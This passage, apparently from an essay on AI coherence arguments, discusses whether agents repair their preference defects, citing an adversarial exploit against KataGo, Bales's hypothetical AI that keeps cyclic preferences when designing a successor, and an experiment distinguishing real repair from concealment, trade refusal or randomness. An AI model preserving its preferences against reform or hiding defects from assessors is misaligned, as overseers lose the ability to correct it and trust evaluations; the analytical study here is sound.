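
An agent might find its defects before anyone else does, since it can question itself privately and as often as it likes. A commenter on the efficiency article argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything because it would correct any bias it knew about and predict its own errors better than people could.

Neither assumption is safe for the agents we can study now. KataGo was much better at Go than the people who copied the trick against it, and had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this self-play caused the weakness, because playing only an opponent that plays the same way may discourage exploration.

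An agent that knows about a defect may also prefer to keep it. Bales imagines an AI that has cyclic preferences among A, B and C and is designing its successor. To remove the cycle, it would have to reverse or drop one of its preferences. If the AI prefers C to A but makes its successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the AI considers a change for the worse. Lichtenstein's student objected to changing his price for much the same reason. Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to reform.

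Bales notes that an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money to fraud, threats or someone who knows more about the stock market. An agent with limited resources might protect itself better by learning about finance than by checking its preferences for inconsistencies. Bales also points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a preference cycle even when each member is consistent. Companies presumably keep this system because the cycles rarely cost them much, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

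### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

To find out which defects selection removes, we need to look at those that didn't cause the losses. A researcher could make many copies of an agent with ten known defects and, for each copy, randomly choose three for adversaries to exploit. The choice should be random because the defects that adversaries find first may also be the easiest to repair.

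In one group, adversaries know about the three chosen defects and trigger each 100 times per period. In a second group, nobody knows about them, but chance triggers them just as often. A third group gets the same amount of training with no extra triggers, to show how much the agents would have improved anyway. All the agents can change in response to their losses.

At the end, the researcher gives a new adversary the full list of ten defects, deletes the agents' records of past trades and makes their choices repeatable. Any defect that an agent had only concealed, avoided by refusing trades or masked with randomness should then cost the agent money again.

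| What the final test finds | What selection removed |
|---|---|
| In the first group, the other seven defects also disappear, more often than in the third group | Incoherence in general |
| The three chosen defects return in the first group but not in the second | Predictability |
| The three stay away in both groups, and the other seven remain as common as in the third | Whatever cost the most, whether or not anyone predicted it |

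An assessor with only one agent can still run the last stage, in which a hired adversary first sees the agent's preferences and the agent's records are then removed. If the agent's losses stay low after both changes, it has probably repaired the defects that this adversary tried to exploit. If losses rise as soon as the adversary sees the preferences, that suggests secrecy was protecting the agent, while if they rise only after the records are removed, that suggests the agent was relying on its memory of past trades.
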